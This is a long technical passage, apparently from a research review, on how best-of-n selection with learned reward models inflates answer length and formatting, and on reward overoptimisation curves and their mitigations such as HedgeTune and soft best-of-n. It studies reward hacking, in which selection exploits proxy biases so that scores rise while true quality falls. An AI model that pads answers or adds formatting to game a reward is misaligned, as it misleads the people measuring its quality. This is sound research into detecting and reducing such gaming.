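Answer lengths are often skewed, with a few answers far longer than the rest. A common model for skewed quantities is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed. Its extremes can be far larger than those of a normal distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the average maximum of 10,000 draws as 3.85 for a standard normal distribution and 49.7 for a log-normal distribution. The latter is about 22 standard deviations above the log-normal distribution's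 mean.

The skew in that case is extreme. Moderate skew matters mainly when the correlation is strong. If the lengths in the worked example were log-normal with the same mean of 200 words and standard deviation of 60, the longest of 64 answers would average about 385 words instead of 341. With a correlation of 0.6 between the reward and the logarithm of length, best-of-64 would return about 299 words, compared with 284 from the formula. With a correlation of 0.17, it would return 225 instead of 224.

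The shape of the reward distribution can matter more. *BEACON* (2025) found that the rewards for a single prompt were often roughly normal, but that on some prompts most answers had high rewards and a few had much lower ones. On those prompts, the best answer is fewer than $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, so the formula predicts too much lengthening. *AdaBoN* (2025), which estimates a smooth reward distribution for each prompt, warns that its method may not suit reward models with discrete scores. The length formula has the same weakness. If a scorer gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5, several candidates will soon share the top score, and drawing more changes little except how the tie is broken.

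At large n, the outcome depends almost entirely on the upper tail of the reward distribution, the rare, very high scores. Yano and colleagues use a theorem that divides most distributions into three classes by how their maximum behaves. In the class that includes the normal distribution, the tail is thin and the maximum grows slowly as n increases. If the rewards have a ceiling, the maximum approaches it and the lengthening stops. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the maximum grows much faster than in a normal one because extreme values are much more common.

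Heavy-tailed errors can also remove the link between length and the highest rewards. Suppose length adds a normally distributed amount to the score, but the reward model occasionally makes a huge error for an unrelated reason, such as an odd phrase. At small n, the returned answers are longer than average, but with thousands of candidates, the winner usually has a huge error and is close to average length. Yano and colleagues cite work by Kwa and others that found that errors dominate at high rewards, especially when they are heavy-tailed. If length's contribution to the score is heavy-tailed instead, most winners at large n are extremely long.

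Best-of-n can favor long answers even when reward and length are negatively correlated. Suppose half the candidates are 150 words long and half are 250. The short ones have an average reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The long ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, perhaps because some add useful detail and others ramble. The correlation between reward and length is about −0.37, so the formula predicts ever shorter answers as n grows. But with 27 candidates of each kind, the expected maximum is 2.00 standard deviations above the mean, so the best short answer and the best long one both average a reward of 3.0. With 128 of each, the best short answer averages 3.6 and the best long one 3.9, so best-of-256 usually returns a long answer.

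Yano and colleagues describe this reversal between correct and incorrect solutions. They scored 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had higher average rewards, but the rewards for incorrect answers often varied more. They did not examine length, but the same pattern could occur wherever long answers vary more in quality than short ones.

A curved relation between length and reward causes a different error. If the reward levels off at around 100 tokens, as Zhao and colleagues found, the average length will stop rising once nearly all the returned answers exceed that length. If the reward instead peaked at a medium length and fell equally on both sides, the correlation could be zero, and selection would make the lengths more uniform without changing their average.

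True quality can also stop rising with length while the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where longer was always better. It continues to reward length beyond that range, where extra words no longer help. The formula may then predict length correctly even though the split between length and quality fails. In the simple split, more sampling always improves $q$, whereas Gao and colleagues observed gold rewards that eventually fell. They also saw optimised models give very long answers when a short one would have been better.

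The formula applies to one prompt at a time. For a set of prompts, the average number of words added is $m_n$ times the average of the product $\rho\,\sigma_L$. Multiplying the average correlation by the average standard deviation instead can give a very different result. Suppose that half the prompts have a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 90 words, and the other half have a correlation of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 30 words. The average correlation is zero, but best-of-64 lengthens answers by an average of 63 words in the first group and shortens them by 21 in the second, so answers are 21 words longer on average across all the prompts.

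## How much longer the selected answers are in experiments

In two studies that measured best-of-n answers at more than one value of n, the average length changed by less than 10% between the smallest and largest n. But neither study started below n = 8, and according to the expected-length formula, more than half of the lengthening would already have happened by the first measurement.

### From best-of-16 to best-of-256

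*BiasReducer* has the longer series. Two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote candidate answers to prompts from Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, chose among them. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then rated the quality of each chosen answer from 1 to 10, with instructions not to reward length or formatting. It separately marked whether the answer was unnecessarily verbose. These are the results for the reward model without any correction.

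| Model writing the answers | n | Average words | Quality | Unnecessarily verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 246 | 4.84 | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 253 | 4.82 | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 265 | 4.96 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 16 | 263 | 4.16 | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 64 | 263 | 4.54 | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 256 | 267 | 4.43 | 74% |

With 16 times as many candidates, Qwen's selected answers became 19 words longer (8%) and Llama's 4 words longer (under 2%). The share of verbose answers did not rise for Qwen, but answers were marked only as verbose or not, so this measure would miss extra padding in answers that were already verbose. For Llama, that share rose by four percentage points even though the length hardly changed.

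The small increases are surprising, because this reward model showed a strong bias toward longer answers on another test in the same paper. The test consists of 1,000 pairs in which one answer was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. RM-Mistral-7B scored the shorter answer higher in only 20.3% of the pairs. However, the answers in each pair came from different chatbots and were chosen to differ greatly in length. Candidates that one model writes for one prompt are probably more alike, so the bias has less effect.

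### What the formula predicts for these values of n

Under the formula, average length rises in proportion to the expected maximum, which is 1.77 for n = 16, 2.34 for n = 64 and 2.83 for n = 256. A straight line fitted to the Qwen results rises by about 18 words for each unit of the expected maximum. Its predicted lengths of 245, 255 and 264 words are within two words of the measured averages, but this is a weak test because a line with two adjustable numbers will often pass close to three points. For Llama, the slope is just under 4 words per unit.

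The slope estimates the average product of the within-prompt correlation and the standard deviation of length. If the standard deviation were 60 words, as in the earlier worked example, the correlation would be about 0.30 for Qwen's answers and 0.06 for Llama's. Selecting with the same reward model can therefore make one model's answers noticeably longer while barely affecting another's.

Extending the lines back to n = 1 gives average lengths of about 214 words for Qwen and 256 for Llama. By that estimate, best-of-256 made Qwen's answers 51 words longer (24%) and Llama's 11 words longer (4%). Nearly two-thirds of each increase would have come between n = 1 and n = 16, where the paper has no measurements.

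Chance could also account for some of the differences. The table of best-of-n results gives neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error. Suppose the length of a selected answer has a standard deviation of 60 words around the average for its prompt. The difference between two separately selected answers then has a standard deviation of about 85 words. Averaged over 100 prompts, the number the paper used to evaluate its reinforcement learning, the difference would have a standard error of about 8.5 words. An increase of 19 words would be a little over two standard errors, and an increase of 4 words could easily be due to chance.

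### The missing length at n = 1

The paper does report the average length of unselected answers in its reinforcement-learning experiment, which used the same two language models. The averages were 274 words for Qwen and 301 for Llama, longer than any of the best-of-n averages. If those figures applied to the best-of-n experiment, best-of-16 would have shortened the answers by 28 words for Qwen and 38 for Llama.

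Selection could in principle have shortened the answers. A reward model might reject rambling or repetitive answers first, which would lower the average length at small n, and then favour longer answers among the good ones. But the judge marked 65% of Qwen's best-of-16 answers as verbose, compared with 53% of its unselected answers, so selection would have had to make the answers both shorter and more padded. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model also lengthened the answers, from 274 to 331 words for Qwen and from 301 to 318 for Llama. The two experiments more likely used different prompts or generation settings, and the paper does not report whether these matched.

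A researcher who has stored the candidates doesn't need a new experiment to find the missing value. Suppose a pool holds $N$ scored candidates for one prompt, and $L_{(k)}$ is the length of the candidate with the $k$-th highest score. The average length that best-of-n would return, over all possible subsets of $n$ candidates from the pool, is

$$\bar L_n = \sum_{k=1}^{N-n+1} \frac{\binom{N-k}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, L_{(k)}.$$

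The fraction is the probability that a random subset of $n$ candidates contains candidate $k$ and none that score higher. At $n = 1$, every candidate has the same weight, so the result is the average length of the candidates in the pool.

For example, the four invented answers about autumn leaves, ordered from highest score to lowest, are 250, 100, 200 and 50 words long. Best-of-1 returns 150 words on average. Best-of-2 weights the lengths by 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0, which gives an average of 192 words. Best-of-3 gives 213 words and best-of-4 gives 250. The same calculation on a pool of 256 candidates gives the whole curve from n = 1 to n = 256, without assuming that rewards are normally distributed.

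Without the start of the curve, a nearly flat series has several possible explanations. The reward may not depend on length within a prompt, or it may rise with length on some prompts and fall on others. It may also rise steeply among short answers and then level off, in which case the selected answers would lengthen mostly at small n. That would be a real length bias, but a researcher who looked only at n = 16 and above would miss it.

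There is some evidence that length influenced the choices at n = 16. A version of the reward model edited to depend less on length and similar properties selected answers 25 to 45 words shorter from the same pools, across both language models and all three values of n. But the edited version may favour short answers, so the gap doesn't measure how much the original lengthened the selected answers.

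### A flat series at a high level

A second study shows that a flat series can be misleading. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained standard reward models as a baseline for a more robust kind they had designed. The training data contained 700,000 comparisons, and the preferred answer was the longer one in about 60% of them. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that preferred answers averaged 167 words and rejected ones 140 in a collection of the same size, drawn from the same sources.

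The standard models take two answers and estimate the probability that the first is better, so choosing the best of eight means comparing the candidates with one another. The expected-length formula assumes a single score per answer, which these models don't produce, so it applies only loosely.

Liu and colleagues used two standard models, with 9 billion and 2 billion parameters, to choose among answers that Gemma-2-9b-it wrote to the AlpacaEval prompts. They measured length in characters.

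| Reward model | n | Average characters | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 8 | 3,072 | 50.1% | 36.9% |
| 9 billion parameters | 64 | 2,992 | 57.6% | 40.5% |
| 2 billion parameters | 8 | 2,264 | 45.8% | 44.2% |
| 2 billion parameters | 64 | 2,316 | 52.2% | 47.3% |

Between n = 8 and n = 64, the average length of the selected answers fell by 3% with the larger model and rose by 2% with the smaller one. These small changes don't rule out a length bias, because at n = 8 the larger model's choices were already about 800 characters (roughly 130 words) longer than the smaller model's. The researchers' robust model chose answers of about 1,770 characters at both values of n.

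A gap of 1,300 characters between two reward models' selections from eight candidates is very large. If both models chose from the same normally distributed lengths, and one always chose the longest answer while the other always chose the shortest, the standard deviation would have to be about 457 characters to produce that gap. Real reward models don't choose so consistently by length, so either the candidates varied even more or the models chose from different pools.

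If the formula held, selection would add about 1.65 times as many characters at n = 64 as at n = 8. The larger model's results don't fit this unless selection added almost nothing at n = 8, which is hard to reconcile with the length of the chosen answers. A reward that levels off as answers get longer, as Zhao and colleagues found in other reward models, would explain the results better. Best-of-8 may already have returned answers long enough for the reward to level off, so that further selection depended on other properties. The win rates are consistent with this, since they rose by 6 to 7 points for both models while length stayed almost constant.

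The larger model's win rate at n = 8 also drops by 13 points when the evaluation adjusts for length. The smaller model's selected answers were shorter, and its win rate drops by less than 2 points. So length probably contributed a lot to the larger model's raw win rate at n = 8, even though it contributed little to the improvement from n = 8 to n = 64.

### The longest of eight answers

Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest. Best-of-8 would choose the same answers if the reward were the number of tokens, so they show the most length that selection could add. All the candidates came from models based on Llama-7B, before any reinforcement learning.

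The first two columns of figures in this table are their measurements. The third is a prediction, obtained by multiplying the increase in length by the within-prompt correlation for their standard reward models (0.72, 0.55 and 0.67).

| Data set | Ordinary answer, tokens | Longest of 8, tokens | Predicted best-of-8 by reward, tokens | Win rate of the longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 141 | 130 | 48% |
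| Stack | 203 | 249 | 228 | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 | 117 | 98 | 52% |

Choosing the longest answer made answers 41% longer on WebGPT, 23% longer on Stack and 98% longer on RLCD. The predictions suggest that the standard reward models would have made them 30%, 12% and 66% longer. These increases are much larger than the changes in the two later studies, partly because they include the step from n = 1 to n = 8. The older reward models also had unusually high correlations with length.

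The longest of eight normally distributed lengths is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The measured increases therefore imply standard deviations of about 29 tokens for WebGPT, 32 for Stack and 41 for RLCD. The Stack figure is probably too low. Singhal and colleagues note that ordinary Stack answers were already close to the length limit, so the longest candidates had little room to be longer.

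Best-of-8 cannot return an answer longer than the longest of its eight candidates, whichever reward model ranks them. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way because it changes what the model writes. On WebGPT, it raised the average length to 230 tokens, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141. If lengths were normally distributed, the longest answer would average 230 tokens only with more than 100,000 candidates.

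The win rates come from a panel of 12 simulated annotators, who judged answers to 500 prompts for each data set. They show a significant advantage only on Stack. Singhal and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to write answers of a target length, with no other reward. On RLCD, its answers averaged 98 tokens and won 64% of the panel's comparisons with ordinary answers. On WebGPT, they averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Both sets were shorter than the longest-of-eight answers but had higher win rates. The researchers suggest that training also changed the writing in other ways, perhaps making it more descriptive, whereas choosing the longest answer only selects from what the model already writes.

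### Bold text and lists

A reward model can also favour formatting, and best-of-n may exploit this with little effect on word count. To test for this preference, Zhang and colleagues removed the formatting from answers that contained bold text or a list, then had reward models compare the two versions. An unbiased model should choose the formatted version about half the time.

Zhang and colleagues began with a baseline reward model, trained on data from which they had removed every answer with these patterns. It chose the bold version 57.5% of the time and the list version 51%. They then added a small number of comparisons in which the formatted answer always won. Adding 0.7% of such comparisons for bold text raised the rate for bold to 88%, and adding 1.4% for lists raised the rate for lists to 79.5%. A reward model trained with both additions chose bold text 83% of the time and lists 80%.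 They conclude that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning can both exploit these biases easily, since changing the format is easier than improving the content.

Such a preference would make formatting more common as n grows. Suppose that 20% of the candidates for a prompt contain a list, and that a list adds half a standard deviation to a normally distributed score. The returned answer would then contain a list about 37% of the time at n = 16, 44% at n = 64 and 50% at n = 256. The actual growth depends on how much formatting adds to the score, which the test with paired answers doesn't measure because it only counts how often the formatted version wins.

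Formatting could therefore spread while the average length stays the same. Putting a phrase in bold adds no words, and turning a paragraph into a list can remove some. A study that measures only length would not detect the change. Researchers could also mistake a reward for lists for a reward for length, because lists may be common in long answers.

Liu and colleagues ran a best-of-n experiment that does have a known starting point. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data and trained a standard and a robust reward model on this data. They then put the same phrase in front of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the candidates, so they knew how common it was before selection. At both n = 8 and n = 64, the standard model selected answers with the phrase more often than the robust model did. The phrase is five words long and some candidates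 already had it, so even if every selected answer had contained it, the phrase would have raised the average length by fewer than five words.

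## The overoptimisation curve of best-of-n sampling

As n grows, the average proxy reward of the returned answers keeps rising, because a larger pool offers more chances of a high score. The gold reward usually rises at first too, but in many experiments it then levels off and falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues note that earlier work had often observed this without measuring it carefully. From experiments in 2022, they developed a short formula for the gold reward as a function of n.

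### The gold and proxy reward models

A version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters generated the answers, and the 6-billion-parameter gold model came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an assistant trained on human feedback. Gao and colleagues labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as better, so the labels had none of the inconsistency of human annotators. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the 100,000 labelled pairs and kept the rest for testing.

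Reward scores have no natural zero, so the researchers shifted each scale so that the language model's ordinary answers averaged zero. They also rescaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of one. An answer with a gold reward of 1 therefore scores one standard deviation above the average ordinary answer.

The paper includes the answers that a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

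| n | Returned answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls, while the gold score rises, falls and rises again. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, although the sponge is the only correct answer in the table, so the gold score is also a rough measure of quality. Random errors like this average out over many prompts, which smooths the curve, but errors that the gold and proxy models share do not, and the experiment can't detect them.

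### How one pool of answers gives the whole curve

Gao and colleagues scored one large pool of answers per prompt and reused it for every value of n. They applied the subset formula given earlier for average length, with gold scores in place of lengths, and credit this estimator to Nakano and colleagues' work on WebGPT. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many pools equals the true expected gold reward of best-of-n. Drawing random subsets and averaging the winners' gold scores would estimate the same number, but more slowly and with more noise.

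The four invented answers about autumn leaves are enough for a small example. Their quality parts serve as the gold scores.

| n | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Quality peaks at n = 3 because the proxy ranks D first even though B is better. A random set of three leaves D out a quarter of the time, and then B wins. With all four candidates in the pool, D always wins.

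The estimate becomes less precise as n approaches the size of the pool. When n equals the pool size, there is only one subset, so each prompt contributes the score of a single answer.

### The formula and its peak

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against KL divergence. To calculate the divergence, rank all the answers that the model might write to a prompt by their proxy reward, and let $u$ be the probability that a single draw scores below a given answer. For an ordinary draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of n draws, its density is $n u^{n-1}$. Best-of-n therefore makes an answer at position $u$ about $n u^{n-1}$ times likelier than before, and the average logarithm of that factor over the returned answers is

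$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, they found that the gold reward closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy.

The square root is a natural choice because, for normally distributed rewards, the expected maximum of n draws, $m_n$, is about 1.3 times $d$ for every n from 4 to 1,000. The term $\alpha d$ therefore grows almost in proportion to $m_n$. If the proxy's errors were only independent normal noise, the gold reward would keep growing at that rate and $\beta$ would be zero. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mainly to selected answers that differ from those in the proxy's training data, where its scores are less reliable. An excessive reward for length could be one such failure, but a curve of reward against n can't show the cause.

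The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. The gold rewards followed the prediction, which is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy rewards.

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0, \qquad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

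(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the value of $d$ where the maximum occurs.)

If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, where the KL divergence is 4 and n is about 147.

| n | KL | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
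| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold reward would return to zero at about 24 million samples, where the selected answers would be no better than ordinary ones.

The curve is very flat near its peak. Any n between about 30 and 1,080 gives at least 95% of the maximum, and best-of-16 gives 90% of it with about a ninth of the samples needed to reach the peak. A study that stops at n = 256 could therefore show a plateau but not the decline.

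The flatness also makes the best n hard to find. If $\beta$ were 0.2 instead of 0.25, the peak would move to about n = 1,400, and if it were 0.3, to about n = 43. But a developer who used n = 147 in either case would lose only 4% of the maximum gold reward.

### Larger reward models, more data and other ways of optimising

Larger proxies were more robust to overoptimisation because their $\beta$ was lower, which made the decline weaker. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly following the logarithm of the parameter count.

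More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no equally regular pattern in its effect on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Repeating the same data hardly helped. Averaged over proxy sizes, the loss on test comparisons was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes. Guessing gives 0.693. One pass through 8,000 distinct comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655.

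The size of the language model mattered less. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one and kept the same proxy, the larger model started with better answers and gained less from selection. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. The best n may therefore depend more on the reward model than on the language model, though they tried only two sizes of language model.

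The formula $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ fitted reinforcement learning best. KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, and the two methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy rewards. Reinforcement learning at first gave a lower gold reward for the same proxy reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher than that of best-of-n.

Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward during reinforcement learning to try to prevent overoptimisation. In these experiments, the penalty had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warn that this result could depend on their settings.

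### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

The derivation of the KL formula treats $u$ as continuous, so the formula is accurate only if the same answer rarely appears twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound in general and that the true divergence can be much lower.

They give the example of a model with only two possible answers, each with a probability of one half. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability $1/2^n$. For large n, the better answer is almost certain, which makes it about twice as likely as before, so the KL divergence approaches $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and never exceeds it. The formula, however, gives 3.17 for n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

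If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For $\delta$ = one in a billion and n = 1,000, that is at most 0.002. Answers of a paragraph or more usually have far lower probabilities, so the formula works well for them. It fails on prompts with a few likely answers. For "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula's value was already clearly too high at about n = 20.

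The correction doesn't change the gold reward measured at each n, or the best n. It moves some points to the left on a plot of reward against KL divergence, because best-of-n reached the same reward with less divergence. Published plots that use the formula therefore make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the proxy scores a best-of-n answer higher than a new ordinary answer at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. If ties are rare, the rate is very close to that limit, since each of the $n+1$ answers is equally likely to have the highest score. For n = 64 the limit is 98.5%, whether the proxy is good or useless. A high win rate according to the proxy is therefore not evidence that the answers are better.

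### How the peak grows with preference data

Aouad and colleagues provided the missing rule for training data in September 2026. If $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, the highest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

Their theory assumes normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a given $K$, no selection method can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and, in this simplified model, give no information about any others. Even perfect use of the data therefore can't do better than choosing the best of those $2M$ answers, or of the fraction $p$ of them that suit the prompt, which limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

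The smaller of the two limits applies, so a larger n soon stops helping when data is scarce, and more data doesn't help when n is small. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing $K$ in proportion to $\log M$. Because $K$ is close to $\log n - 1$, n would then grow as a power of the number of comparisons.

To test the effect of the amount of training data, they had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write 600 answers to each of 1,000 Arena prompts. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then used the proxies to select answers to 128 new prompts, with 8,192 candidates for each. They recorded each proxy's highest gold reward at any n and fitted a straight line to these values as a function of $\sqrt{\log M}$.

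| Proxy parameters | Labels | Variation explained by $\sqrt{\log M}$ | Variation explained by $\log M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| 4 billion | Exact | 97.2% | not given here |

Gold reward at the peak clearly grows far more slowly than the amount of data, $M$. A linear fit in $M$ explained only 57% of the variation for the smallest proxy with exact labels. It is much less certain whether the growth follows $\sqrt{\log M}$ or $\log M$, because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured the square root for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies but not for the smallest.

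The rule also differs from Gao and colleagues' formula in that it gives the best reward a certain amount of data allows, which levels off once $K$ exceeds $\log M$. It does not predict how far the gold reward falls if a developer keeps increasing n.

### Whether the gold reward has to fall

An imperfect proxy doesn't always cause the true reward to decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Whether a decline occurs depends on whether the proxy's errors affect the highest-scoring answers.

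Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four possible curves for best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. As n increases, the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They present a theorem that any bounded, non-negative true reward changes direction at most once.

That claim is too broad. Suppose an answer is correct if its proxy score is between the 70th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and incorrect otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a correct answer 29% of the time at n = 1, 88% at n = 10, 10% at n = 1,000 and almost always at n = 100,000. The claim holds if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That may be a reasonable assumption for averages over many prompts, but a developer who finds one peak can't be sure it is the only one.

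For problems with a correct answer, Yano and colleagues estimate where the decline begins. If correct answers have a higher average reward but incorrect ones vary more, the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for correct answers, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are those for incorrect ones.

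This estimate can be far too low at practical values of n. In the earlier example of short and long answers, the formula gives about 7, but the two groups' expected maxima are equal only at about n = 54. The formula relies on the approximation $\sqrt{2\log n}$, and the exponential magnifies its error. Yano and colleagues describe $n^\star$ as a rough scale, not the exact best n.

### Choosing n or softening the maximum

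The simplest remedy for overoptimisation is to stop at a smaller n. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, finds the best value from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It converts each proxy score to its position $u$ between 0 and 1. If $r_t(u)$ is the average true reward at that position, the expected true reward of best-of-n is $\int_0^1 r_t(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$. Setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives

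$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The factor $1+n\ln u$ is positive only near the top of the ranking, which at n = 64 means roughly the top 1.5% of answers. Increasing n further therefore helps only if those answers are better than the ones just below them.

The method needs true scores, which could come from a stronger reward model or a language-model judge that takes too much compute to run on every answer. If that judge shares the proxy's length bias, its scores may not show the decline, and HedgeTune will choose too large an n.

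Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no true scores. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the proxy rewards for a prompt, treats the one with the higher mean as the rewards of correct answers, and estimates $n^\star$ from both. But the two groups of answers might differ in something else, such as style or length, and the estimate would then have little to do with correctness.

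Another option is to keep all n candidates but choose among them less strictly. Soft best-of-n returns candidate $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\lambda r_j}},$$

where $r_i$ is its proxy reward. At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. For the four answers about leaves, $\lambda = 4$ returns D 65% of the time and B 29%. The average quality is 1.09, compared with 1.00 for ordinary best-of-4, because B sometimes wins.

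Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when this affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. The test favours soft best-of-n because the researchers built in the kind of error that softening is meant to correct. They also trained small proxies on labels from a separate gold model. Where overoptimisation occurred, a well-chosen n or $\lambda$ avoided the decline, but where proxy scores consistently conflicted with the gold model's, it was best not to select by proxy score at all.

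*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how well any method could do with an imperfect reward model. The limit depends on the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers, $\varepsilon^2$, and on a coverage number $C$, which measures how much likelier good answers would have to become. If the language model writes a good answer 1% of the time and the goal is to return only good ones, $C$ is 100. In the worst case, every method falls short of the goal by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is 2.5 times $\varepsilon$ in this example.

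A reward model's average error can be small even if some errors are serious, because the serious ones may be rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets an absurdly high score. The chance that a pool contains such an answer is 1% at n = 10 and 63% at n = 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can be as good as any method if n is well chosen and the language model meets a strict coverage condition, but can get worse if n is too large.

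An alternative called InferenceTimePessimism accepts or rejects candidates at random, using a rule that limits how much likelier any answer can become. Beyond a certain point, additional samples no longer raise the proxy reward, so they can't cause further overoptimisation. On GSM8K mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell with several language models, whereas that of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall. The developer still has to choose how strict the limit should be, and one that is too strict prevents the method from selecting rare answers that really are better.

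## How much of the overoptimisation is due to length

No published experiment appears to have measured how much of the fall in true quality under best-of-n comes from longer answers. Length could cause such a fall, and a simple model of its effect reproduces the shape of the curve that Gao and colleagues found. But other faults in a reward model can produce the same shape, and the two studies with the most relevant evidence examined training methods rather than best-of-n.

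### Noise and unreliable extremes

Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Gao and colleagues discuss their results using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of several ways this happens.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy reward contains noise, so an answer with a very high score is usually partly good and partly lucky. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, it accounts for a fixed share of the gain in proxy reward, as in the earlier split between quality and length. It therefore slows the improvement in gold reward but can't reverse it. Gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or something else was wrong with the proxy.

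They suspect the main cause is extremal Goodhart, in which a feature indicates quality among ordinary answers but not among extreme ones. They think it accounts for most of $\beta$, the coefficient that bends the curve downwards, but did not test this separately.

They also didn't show that length was the feature involved. Their example of a reward model that keeps rewarding length after it stops helping is hypothetical, and the overlong answers they reported came from other experiments. In their other example, length and quality both increase with informativeness. This illustrates a third kind of Goodhart effect, causal Goodhart, which they expect to behave like noise. Length could therefore contribute to either part of the curve, or to neither.

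In the reversal that Yano and colleagues describe, a wider spread of scores among incorrect answers is enough to cause a decline, even without a feature like length.

### A toy model of the cost of length

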